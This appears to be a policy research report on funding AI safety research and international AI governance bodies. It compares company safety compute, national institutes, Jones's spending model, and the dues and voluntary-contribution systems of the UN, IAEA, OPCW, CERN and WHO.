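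One company's safety compute may therefore cost several times as much as all the national institutes combined. Much of it improves the company's own products, and the research is an international public good only to the extent that the company publishes the results.

Spending on capabilities is far larger. On the same assumptions, Anthropic spends $19 billion to $28 billion a year on compute for its other research and development, about 16 times as much as on safety. The British institute's planned £60 million a year (about $80 million) would pay for roughly 18 hours of Anthropic's total compute at the third-quarter rate.

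### The international network

The national institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US commerce secretary launched it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Hey.paris now describes the American membership as nominal.

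The members exchange methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. This matters because two institutes can get different scores for the same model just by wording the tasks differently or running them in different languages.

The network's members pay from their own public budgets. DSIT funds the British institute from its budget, and the American one is part of a federal standards agency. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies. The EU pays from its own budget. The network seems to have no dues or common budget, so it can run joint tests only when members lend their staff. A country with a small institute can do little of this joint work, and a country without one contributes nothing.

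In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that governments should strengthen the network and link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that the two could agree on what to measure and how. That would add work for institutes whose budgets come from national ministries with national priorities.

### Jones's estimate of the right level

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known attempt to calculate how much would be enough. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk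 of about 0.3%.

In the model, a country chooses what share of income, s, to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best choice satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The effectiveness of spending is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Multiplied together they give 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

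The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. Its baseline inputs are:

- a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, arriving after ten years
- half of that risk removable, however much the country spends
- a full year's GDP removing half of the removable part
- a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, which Jones reduces to about 120 because the danger comes later and he discounts the future
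- no value on future generations.

The result is spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the figure falls to 8.3%, and if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. Giving some weight to a future population as large as today's raises it to 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

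The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's valuation of the risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, yet Jones values removing all of that risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The mismatch seems to come from the formula in his March 2025 version, which includes the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

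Counting the cost of all ten years reduces the best level of spending to zero with Jones's other baseline inputs, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the corrected formula gives about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones concludes that a 1% risk justifies very large spending even on a purely selfish calculation. The corrected formula doesn't support that, but it does support very large spending if the researchers are about right.

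The inputs for how effective spending would be are also guesses. Nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and the amount would be very different for alignment research, monitoring and a slower pace of development.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates what society would pay to remove the existential risk from AI completely. The model assumes that advanced AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. Even with a risk of about 1%, a planner in the model acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. This is a ceiling on what safety is worth. The right budget is lower if research removes only part of the risk or costs much less than people would pay.

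These percentages are also not research budgets. Most of the 4% during the pandemic was activity that people gave up, and the cost of reducing AI risk could likewise include slower releases and lost sales. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts 1% of US GDP at about $290 billion a year (OOMs are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The field could not sensibly spend that much on research now, but $290 billion is so much larger than the amounts above that even a much smaller estimate of the right level would justify a large increase.

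### A fixed share of research budgets

Other proposals skip the valuation and set a share of resources that developers should devote to safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although it is a share of compute rather than of budget. For Anthropic, a third of research compute would cost roughly $7 billion to $10 billion a year.

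In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible within a year. A pledge like this is hard for outsiders to enforce, because they cannot see how a company uses its compute, and much safety work also improves the product.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to address the second difficulty. Auditors inside the company would check that it spent a minimum share of its compute on safety, and the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. This would turn private safety work into a public good, and a company that used its safety allowance for capability research would reveal the results to its rivals. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, and then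 encouraging companies to move resources towards safety research or wider use of existing AI.

Gan studies whether the extra compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers. In his starting allocation, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Taking more from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the better models and extra compute that customers would get when capability research finishes. In his baseline, taking compute from customers loses less value if they can use what capability research later frees up. If they can't, capability research should give up some compute as well.

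He also finds that safety work should come early, because the knowledge it produces protects against every later danger. In his scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services over 18 months of rapid progress, and early safety spending cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumptions, so these results are better evidence for spending early than for spending any particular share on safety.

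### Constraints other than money

Anthropic's draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. More money for one safety team can move researchers away from another, and training new ones takes years. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, which is one reason compute shares are an imperfect measure of effort.

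This constraint is loosening as AI does more of the research. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. A funder can now buy some research labour by buying compute, but people still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

More funding also doesn't guarantee access to models, which depends on law or the company's consent. An institute that cannot examine a model before release learns little from having twice the budget. The EU's AI Office gained inspection powers in August 2026, according to veda.ng. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

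A grant for compute would help university researchers much more than a safety team inside a leading AI developer. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. University researchers could rent some of the rest, so their problem is mostly money. Managers at a leading developer must take compute away from customers or capability research to give their safety team more.

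### The worst-funded output

An international incident-reporting network looks like the worst funded of the six outputs. National institutes spend much of their money testing companies' models, and the British one also maintains a free testing tool called Inspect. Developers pay for alignment research because it improves their products. Scientific assessments are cheap and have sponsors. Finlay describes one as UK-funded, and the UN panel published its first assessment in July 2026.

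Inspections under an international agreement probably get even less money, but a larger budget would achieve little until states sign one. A network for sharing reports of AI incidents could start now. Britain's Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish regular reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. But there seems to be no international office with its own budget to collect such reports and warn other countries.

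This judgement is only moderately firm. National cybersecurity agencies already handle some AI incidents within much larger budgets, so actual spending on them is higher than it looks. An incident desk is also cheap to run, so the dollar shortfall is probably larger for alignment methods that no company expects to profit from.

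## When do compulsory membership dues work?

An international office for AI incidents would need money every year, including years when no government was thinking about it. Compulsory membership dues look well suited to this because each government owes its share for as long as it belongs. But nobody can force a government to pay, and in 2026 the UN, the nuclear inspectorate and the chemical weapons inspectorate all ran short of cash.

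### How the UN divides its budget

Many international bodies start from the scale that the UN uses to divide its regular budget among its members. That budget pays for the UN's staff and everyday work. The General Assembly sets the scale every three years according to each country's capacity to pay. The calculation begins with gross national income, averaged over several years and converted into dollars. The committee behind the current scale reported using market exchange rates for every country except Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

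The UN General Assembly's resolution for 2025–27 then adds a deduction for debt, a discount for low incomes, and upper and lower limits. The table applies these adjustments to the United States and Ethiopia. Its income and debt figures are rounded, so the middle rows are approximate.

| Step | United States | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world income (about $92 trillion) | $23 trillion, or 25% | $110 billion, or 0.12% |
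| Deduct an eighth of foreign debt (lower-income countries only) | No change | Debt of $30 billion, so income falls to $106 billion |
| Discount for low income per head | None; the share rises to cover other countries' discounts | Income counts as $28 billion, or 0.03% |
| Limits | The 22% ceiling applies | The 0.01% cap for the least developed countries applies |
| Bill on a budget of $3.45 billion | About $759 million | About $345,000 |

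The debt deduction assumes that a country repays its foreign debt over eight years. Countries whose income per head is below the world average also get a low-income discount equal to 80% of the percentage gap. The average Ethiopian income was about $900 a year, 92% below the world average of roughly $11,800, which gives a discount of 74%. Only about a quarter of Ethiopia's income therefore counts.

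The final bills come to about $2.20 per American and a quarter of a cent per Ethiopian. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, or about $34,500.

The UN bases each country's dues mainly on national income and takes no account of how much the country gains from the UN. This can be unfair, but it gives governments no reason to understate those gains, and they can't easily hide their national income.

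The ceiling on the American share of UN dues is a political compromise. Other members pay more so that the United States can pay less, and in return the UN depends a little less on American money. It still depends heavily on the United States and China, since China's share is 20%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

### Nuclear inspections

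The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't turning civilian material into weapons, and it calls these checks safeguards. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and almost all of it comes from dues. Safeguards take 39% of the dues, or €172.4 million, which is roughly what all the national AI safety institutes spend combined.

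The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts with the UN scale, raises the largest payer's rate back to 25%, and cuts most other rates by about 4% so that the total is 100%. Members pay these base rates for everything in the regular budget except safeguards.

Poorer members have long had a discount on their safeguards dues, known as shielding, and 32 richer members pay extra to cover it. The agency began to phase out the discount in 2006, over 7 to 25 years depending on the country. Only the last group still has one, and its members pay 88% of their base rate in 2026. A country with a base rate of 0.01% pays about €15,200 towards safeguards instead of €17,200.

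A saving of €2,000 a year hardly matters to a finance ministry, and the discount should disappear in the early 2030s. The discount's value was probably more political. Many developing countries saw inspections as mainly serving the security of richer states, and shielding made it easier for them to accept the cost. A temporary discount could do the same for AI inspections, which some developing countries may also see as a concern mainly of rich countries.

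The agency's larger problem is that its dues don't cover the work its members want. Members agreed to zero nominal growth for 2026–27, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros each year regardless of inflation. The agency's staff had proposed an increase of 3.8% a year to keep up with costs, and dropping it cut €51 million from the plan over two years. The agency has also gained 20 members in ten years. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that repeated zero-growth budgets were cuts in real terms and could not continue without affecting the work, but it still supported the budget.

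In *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026), former officials Tilemann and Carlson trace this policy to the Geneva Group, a club of large Western contributors. In the 1980s, the group began to insist on zero real growth in budgets across the UN system, and later on zero nominal growth, regardless of what each organisation did. Some of the same governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital.

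As a result, the 2026 plan includes €187.6 million of work that will happen only if somebody volunteers the money. Preventing the theft of nuclear material is the extreme case, with €7.3 million from dues and €43 million yet to be raised. The regular budget covers a larger share of safeguards, but it still lacks about 23% of the money for carrying them out.

Even the most sensitive inspections relied partly on voluntary contributions. Monitoring Iran's nuclear commitments cost about €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from such contributions (IAEA, 2025). In August 2025, pledges covered the work only until January 2026.

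Dues have been a steadier source of income for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than voluntary contributions. In 2024 its income from dues rose by 2%, in line with its budget, while voluntary contributions fell by 11.4%, according to its accounts.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, its members planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations pick up tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Every member can access the data.

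The best place for a station may be a remote island whose government has no interest in paying for one. Under the treaty, the organisation therefore pays to build and run the main stations, using dues set on the UN scale. A state that pays for its own station can deduct part of the cost from its dues.

The arrangement is different for 120 auxiliary earthquake stations, many of which existed before the treaty. The host country pays to run them, since it wants to know about earthquakes anyway, and the organisation pays to bring them up to standard and transmit the data. Dues therefore cover the incremental cost, which is the extra cost of benefiting other countries. An AI incident network could divide its costs in the same way, with each country paying for its own cybersecurity office and dues paying for the shared reporting system and for connecting countries that could not afford to join.

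The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory commission collects the dues in the meantime. The United States contributes roughly $32 million a year to the treaty's verification system, according to Exchange Monitor. One likely reason is that the system's stations give the US government readings from places where it could not easily put a station of its own. An AI monitoring body could also start collecting dues before its members finish ratifying a full agreement, provided that it gives them something useful early on.

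### Chemical weapons

Dues are poorly suited to costs that one country is responsible for, such as verifying that it destroys its chemical weapons. If the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relied only on dues based on the UN scale of assessments, Ethiopia would help to pay for inspecting American and Russian stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead makes the country that possesses the weapons pay for destroying them and for the international inspectors who verify it, unless the OPCW's executive council decides otherwise. Dues pay for the rest, including inspections of ordinary chemical factories.

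Requiring the country that created a danger to pay for checking that it is gone internalises an externality. This worked reasonably well under the Chemical Weapons Convention for the United States, which finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, and for Russia, though payments sometimes arrived late. It did not work for Syria, which joined during a civil war in 2013. Other countries paid for most of the Syrian operation through voluntary contributions.

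Syria is again the difficult case. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors found large quantities of chemical weapons his government had never declared. Voluntary contributions pay for part of the inspectors' work there, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

The possessor-pays rule would fit an AI agreement better, because the countries with the largest training runs are rich enough to pay. The inspectors would still need some money of their own, so that a country couldn't delay an inspection by delaying its payment.

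### CERN and a joint AI safety laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, funds its research through membership dues. European governments founded it by treaty in the 1950s. Each of its roughly 25 member states pays in proportion to its net national income, averaged over several years, up to 25% of total dues. The total is well over 1 billion Swiss francs a year, and Germany, the largest payer, contributes about a fifth of it.

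CERN publishes its results, so anyone can use the physics. Its members also get benefits that outsiders don't, such as contracts for their companies, jobs for their citizens and votes on what to build. These private benefits give each country people who will defend the payments. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save about €20 million a year. Scientists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks. Spain left in 1969 but rejoined in 1983.

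Several proposals would copy this for AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers far more computing power and access to models than they could get separately. They cautioned that the project might draw good researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, and that those companies might not want to share their models.

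The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a more ambitious "CERN for AI" that would build advanced models as well as study their safety. It estimated the cost at about €30–35 billion over three years. The average cost per year would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay annually, and dues seem unlikely to raise that much. CERN's annual income would cover only about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate.

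A laboratory limited to safety research could be much cheaper. Suppose it cost $500 million a year and the members of the international network of AI institutes split the cost in proportion to national income. Based on rounded figures for 2025, the United States would owe about $235 million, the EU $155 million, Britain $30 million and Kenya $1 million.

Under CERN's ceiling, the United States and the EU would each pay $125 million, and every other member's dues would more than double. Britain would owe about $65 million, not far below the $80 million a year it had planned for its entire national institute. A ceiling that works among 193 countries can push too much of the cost onto medium-sized members when the group includes two very large economies.

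Governments would find CERN's terms harder to accept for a joint AI laboratory. CERN's founders ruled out military work and required it to publish its results, which was easy to accept because no company or army had much use for its discoveries. AI safety research overlaps with capabilities research, so a joint laboratory might do better to concentrate on tests and monitoring tools.

### Arrears and the UN's cash shortage

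A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its debts reach two years' dues. It can therefore stay almost two years behind indefinitely and still vote. The United States' dues are 22% of the UN's annual budget, so two years' dues equal 44% of one year's budget.

The UN collected only 76.7% of its 2025 dues and ended the year with a record $1.56 billion unpaid (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). The United States owed about 95% of the debt. It had often paid late, but now it was refusing to pay. The UN cannot borrow from banks, so it had to slow its spending. About 70% of its regular budget goes on staff. In January 2026 António Guterres, the secretary-general, warned that the money could run out by July.

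An old accounting rule worsened the UN's cash shortage. If the UN billed its members $100, received $77 and spent all of it, the rule treated the missing $23 as unspent money. The UN then had to credit that amount against its members' future bills, even for members that had not paid. On 30 June the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial. Otherwise, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of the 2026 budget. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller compared the reform to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair, and said that the regular budget had no cash beyond August.

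In September the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget. According to InfoQuest's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026), a UN spokesman said this removed the risk of the country losing its vote in 2027, although it still owed $1.312 billion. The United States may have had other motives, but the payment is what one would expect from a government that values its vote and sees no reason to pay more than it needs to keep it.

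The sanction is even less effective when a country can't pay. Venezuela owes about $38 million and has already lost its vote, and the UN doesn't expect it to pay.

By the end of September, 141 of the 193 UN members had paid their 2026 dues in full, up from 136 a year before, according to the Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion, with more than 90% owed by one country. Unpaid dues for peacekeeping, which has a separate budget, are higher, at $4.1 billion.

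Members that pay their dues still bear the consequences when others do not. IISD reports that the UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres has proposed cutting another 1.2% in 2027.

Inspection bodies have also had trouble collecting dues. IAEA members owed €124.2 million in unpaid dues in May, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented. In June, the agency had only enough cash to last until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid for the year, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

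*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October. The unpaid €13.6 million was about two-thirds of the shortfall, so other members must also have been behind. The director-general said that operations would stop in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027. The pause included work in Syria that voluntary contributions partly fund, which suggests that gifts are a poor substitute for dues when dues pay the staff who carry out the work.

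A member can also leave, and the threat of losing its vote does not deter a government that no longer wants one. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies.

### AI bodies and dues

No international AI body seems to be funded by its own membership dues. Neither the network of national institutes nor the UN's scientific panel on AI collects any. When the General Assembly set up the panel, it asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to support it "within existing resources". The UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO supply its staff, according to a United Nations transcript, so governments already pay for a little AI work through their dues to those organisations. When a reporter pointed out that the UN had no resources to spare, Guterres said he had no doubt that funding could be found.

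The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, is the organisation most likely to introduce dues. It is intergovernmental, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia joined, but no Western country did (The Decoder, *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*). By November, China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which is based on a Foreign Ministry briefing.

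The organisation has not announced a scale of dues. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, but these are a gift from China, not part of a shared budget.

A fair scale of dues would be difficult to design for this membership. China's rate at the UN is 20%, against about 2% for Russia and 1.4% for Brazil, so China would pay roughly four-fifths of the cost under a scale based on the UN's but without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 25%, the other members, many of them poor, would have to pay three-quarters. The organisation will probably be small or mostly Chinese-funded, at least at first. If China provided most of the money, it would have a good deal of influence over which AI risks the organisation worked on.

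### What makes members pay

A treaty helps because it turns a contribution into a debt. If the United States had only promised to give generously, nobody would have counted the $725 million as owed. But a treaty is not enough to get governments to pay on time, because the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW all have treaties and are still paid late.

Countries seem more likely to pay their dues when an organization has a narrow task they care about. In fiscal 2025 the American government planned to pay everything it still owed to NATO, the IAEA and the OPCW, and nothing to the UN's regular budget. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that American funding for the Great Lakes Fisheries Commission, which controls a parasite that kills fish, also stayed at about its previous level. A narrow task doesn't guarantee payment, though. A year later the OPCW was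 short of American money too.

A sanction for non-payment works on governments that can pay and want to keep what they would lose. Tilemann and Carlson think the IAEA's rule, under which members more than two years in arrears can lose their votes, has been enough to prevent long defaults. The rule does little about late payment. An AI body could set the limit at one year, and could also withhold jobs, contracts and places on committees. It should be careful about withholding warnings of AI incidents, because a country that doesn't receive them is more likely to become the weak link that endangers everyone else.

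The body also needs a reserve large enough to cover a missed payment by its largest member. If that member pays 25% of the budget, covering a missed year takes a reserve of three months' spending. The OPCW had a reserve of €8 million, about five weeks' spending, and has used it up. The IAEA is seeking to raise its reserve to one month's spending.

An incident desk could meet these conditions fairly easily, because it would have one task and a small budget. If it cost $20 million a year and dues followed the UN scale, the United States would owe $4.4 million, Ethiopia $2,000 and the smallest members $200 each, which may be less than it would cost to collect. A three-month reserve would be $5 million. Adding the desk to the budget of an organisation that already bills its members would be simpler, as long as the desk's money stayed separate and a cash crisis elsewhere couldn't shut it down.

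## What happens to a body that lives on voluntary contributions?

The UN's scientific panel on AI collects no dues, so it depends on voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has relied mostly on such contributions for more than thirty years. They let it grow far beyond what its members would agree to fund through dues. They also gave donors a large say in what it worked on and left it highly vulnerable when its biggest donor withdrew.

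### How the World Health Organization came to depend on gifts

WHO divides its dues among members on a scale close to the UN's, and until the 1980s those dues supplied most of its money. In 1982 the members froze the dues budget in real terms, and in 1993 they froze it in nominal terms, the same policy that now constrains the nuclear inspectorate. Donors who wanted more work on a particular disease paid for it themselves, and around 1990 these voluntary contributions overtook the dues. In 2022–23 the dues came to $957 million, about 14% of the $6.7 billion two-year budget that members had approved.

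In 2020–21, donors earmarked about nine-tenths of their voluntary contributions to WHO for particular programmes or countries, and WHO could spend only about 4% of the money as it chose.

Earmarking does little harm as long as a body has enough unrestricted money to fill the gaps. Suppose an AI agency has a budget of 100 and wants to spend half on testing models and half on an incident desk. Donors like testing and earmark 50 for it. The other 50 comes from dues, which the agency can spend freely, so it funds the desk and carries out its plan. Now suppose dues bring in only 16 and donors earmark the other 84 for testing. The desk gets 16 instead of 50, although the total budget is the same.

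Before the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, WHO had halved its planned spending on outbreaks and crises, from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Margaret Chan, then its director-general, told the *New York Times* that donors' interests drove her budget. WHO responded slowly to the epidemic partly because of donors' earmarking, but also because its income had suffered after the 2008 financial crisis and its officials hesitated for months before declaring an emergency.

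Polio eradication took about a quarter of WHO's budget in 2018–19. The Gates Foundation gave WHO about $5.5 billion in grants between 2000 and 2024, more than half of it for polio, according to an analysis in *BMJ Global Health* (2025). Polio was a reasonable use of the money, because eradication is a weakest-link good that poor countries can't finance alone. But the grants show how far one donor's priorities can shape an agency that 194 governments nominally run.

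Earmarked grants also cost money to administer. WHO's standard overhead charge is 13%, but many donors pay less and members' dues have to make up the difference, so members who pay their dues subsidise projects chosen by other members.

### Higher dues and the American withdrawal

The Covid-19 pandemic persuaded members that this had gone too far. In May 2022 they agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the 2022–23 base budget, which excludes emergency appeals and polio, by 2030–31 at the latest. That would be about $2.2 billion every two years. They raised dues by 20% for 2024–25 and agreed in May 2025 to raise them by another 20% for 2026–27.

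By then President Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO. The country had given WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, of which only about $210 million was dues and the rest was voluntary. Once the government had decided to leave, WHO could no more collect the dues it was owed than it could count on voluntary contributions. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026 with roughly $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 still unpaid, although Congress had made payment of the current year's dues a condition of leaving when it approved membership in 1948.

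Two rises of 20% increase the dues by 44%. But unless other members take over the American share of 22%, the dues will bring in just under $1.1 billion, only about 12% more than in 2022–23. This would cover about a quarter of the base budget for 2026–27, which members set at $4.2 billion after WHO's staff first proposed $5.3 billion. WHO planned to cut nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. In February 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported that it had raised about 85% of the $4.2 billion. Emergency preparedness was among the areas still short of money.

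The UN's refugee agency, which gets almost nothing from dues, is in a worse position. It raised about $3 billion towards a 2026 budget of $8.5 billion, according to ABC Color's *ACNUR cuenta con menos de la mitad de los fondos necesarios* (2026), and has cut nearly 8,000 jobs since 2024. For 2027 it reduced its budget by 16% and expected to raise $2.7 billion. Its budget is based on what refugees need, so some shortfall is normal even in a good year, but an agency that expects to raise less than 40% of its budget cannot plan much.

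New organisations will have to raise money while aid budgets may be shrinking. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, estimates that by 2030 health aid could fall 55% from its pandemic peak, and total development aid by around 35%, according to UA.News' *By 2030, health assistance could fall 55% from the pandemic peak*. An AI body could avoid some of the competition for aid by raising money from technology or security ministries instead.

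### Does earmarked money work less well?

The best evidence comes from development projects. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg compared World Bank projects with more and less earmarked money. They found that earmarking raised the bank's supervision costs and lowered the ratings evaluators later gave the projects. Their explanation is that donors who want control demand extra reports, which leaves staff less time for the projects.

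A plain comparison could mislead, because donors may earmark money for the most difficult places, where projects would do badly however they were financed. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects a project's success only by changing how much earmarked money it gets. The method depends on that assumption, which nobody can fully test.

Other studies have found similar results. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found in 2024 that organisations more dependent on earmarked money tended to score worse in donor governments' own ratings. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria found that core funding, which donors do not earmark, was associated with better results in UN Development Programme projects.

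These findings support core funding, but they don't show that a body should refuse earmarked money. They compare earmarked money with flexible money, but a donor who can't earmark may give nothing. Most of the projects also have local goals, such as building roads or running clinics, which evaluators can rate fairly easily. A scientific panel or an incident desk produces something quite different, and the extra reporting might burden it more or less than it burdens a development bank.

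### Which countries volunteer

The theory in the second section predicts that large countries will pay part of small countries' share. Contributions to the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, a partnership that raised money for tests, treatments and vaccines, provide a rough check. The partnership calculated a "fair share" for each richer country, based on the size of its economy and how much it would gain from a faster recovery in world trade. In the first round, only six countries gave their share or more: Canada, Germany, Kuwait, Norway, Saudi Arabia and Sweden.

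Four of these six are small or medium-sized economies. Norway and Sweden have given an unusually large share of their income as aid for decades, and Saudi Arabia chaired the G20 in 2020. Germany became WHO's largest donor in 2020–21 because it wanted to keep the agency going while the first Trump administration was trying to leave it. These explanations are plausible guesses, and six countries are too few to test them, but they suggest that a habit of giving and a desire for international standing matter at least as much as the size of a country's economy.

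The donors who give WHO flexible money are a narrower group, mostly European governments such as Britain, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. An AI body that wants money without conditions should probably ask these donors first, and should expect governments with large AI industries to attach more conditions.

### The UN panel on AI

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three-year terms. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. In the resolution that set up the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly provided no new money but encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency".

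The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. On the last page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the donors "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" for their financial and in-kind contributions. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The page doesn't list the amounts.

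The secretariat also depends on donors. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates it, had only a handful of permanent posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press's *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. Two of the secretariat's staff work on fundraising and logistics.

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence. They point out that outsiders cannot tell how much each donor gave, how much of it was in kind, or what conditions came with it. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a panel which warns about power concentrated in rich countries and technology firms is funded by three rich governments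 and a fund built on technology wealth.

Members' employers are another possible source of influence, besides donors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a research director at Meta, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested limiting each working group to three experts with industry ties and hearing from other companies through a separate advisory council. The Assembly adopted a looser rule that allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation.

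The evidence can also lean towards the companies. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet relies on such assessments for many of its claims about what AI can do. For example, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, points out that the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on two of Anthropic's own pages and a post by a partner in the same project. Funding independent tests might correct this, but paying for the panel entirely out of dues would not.

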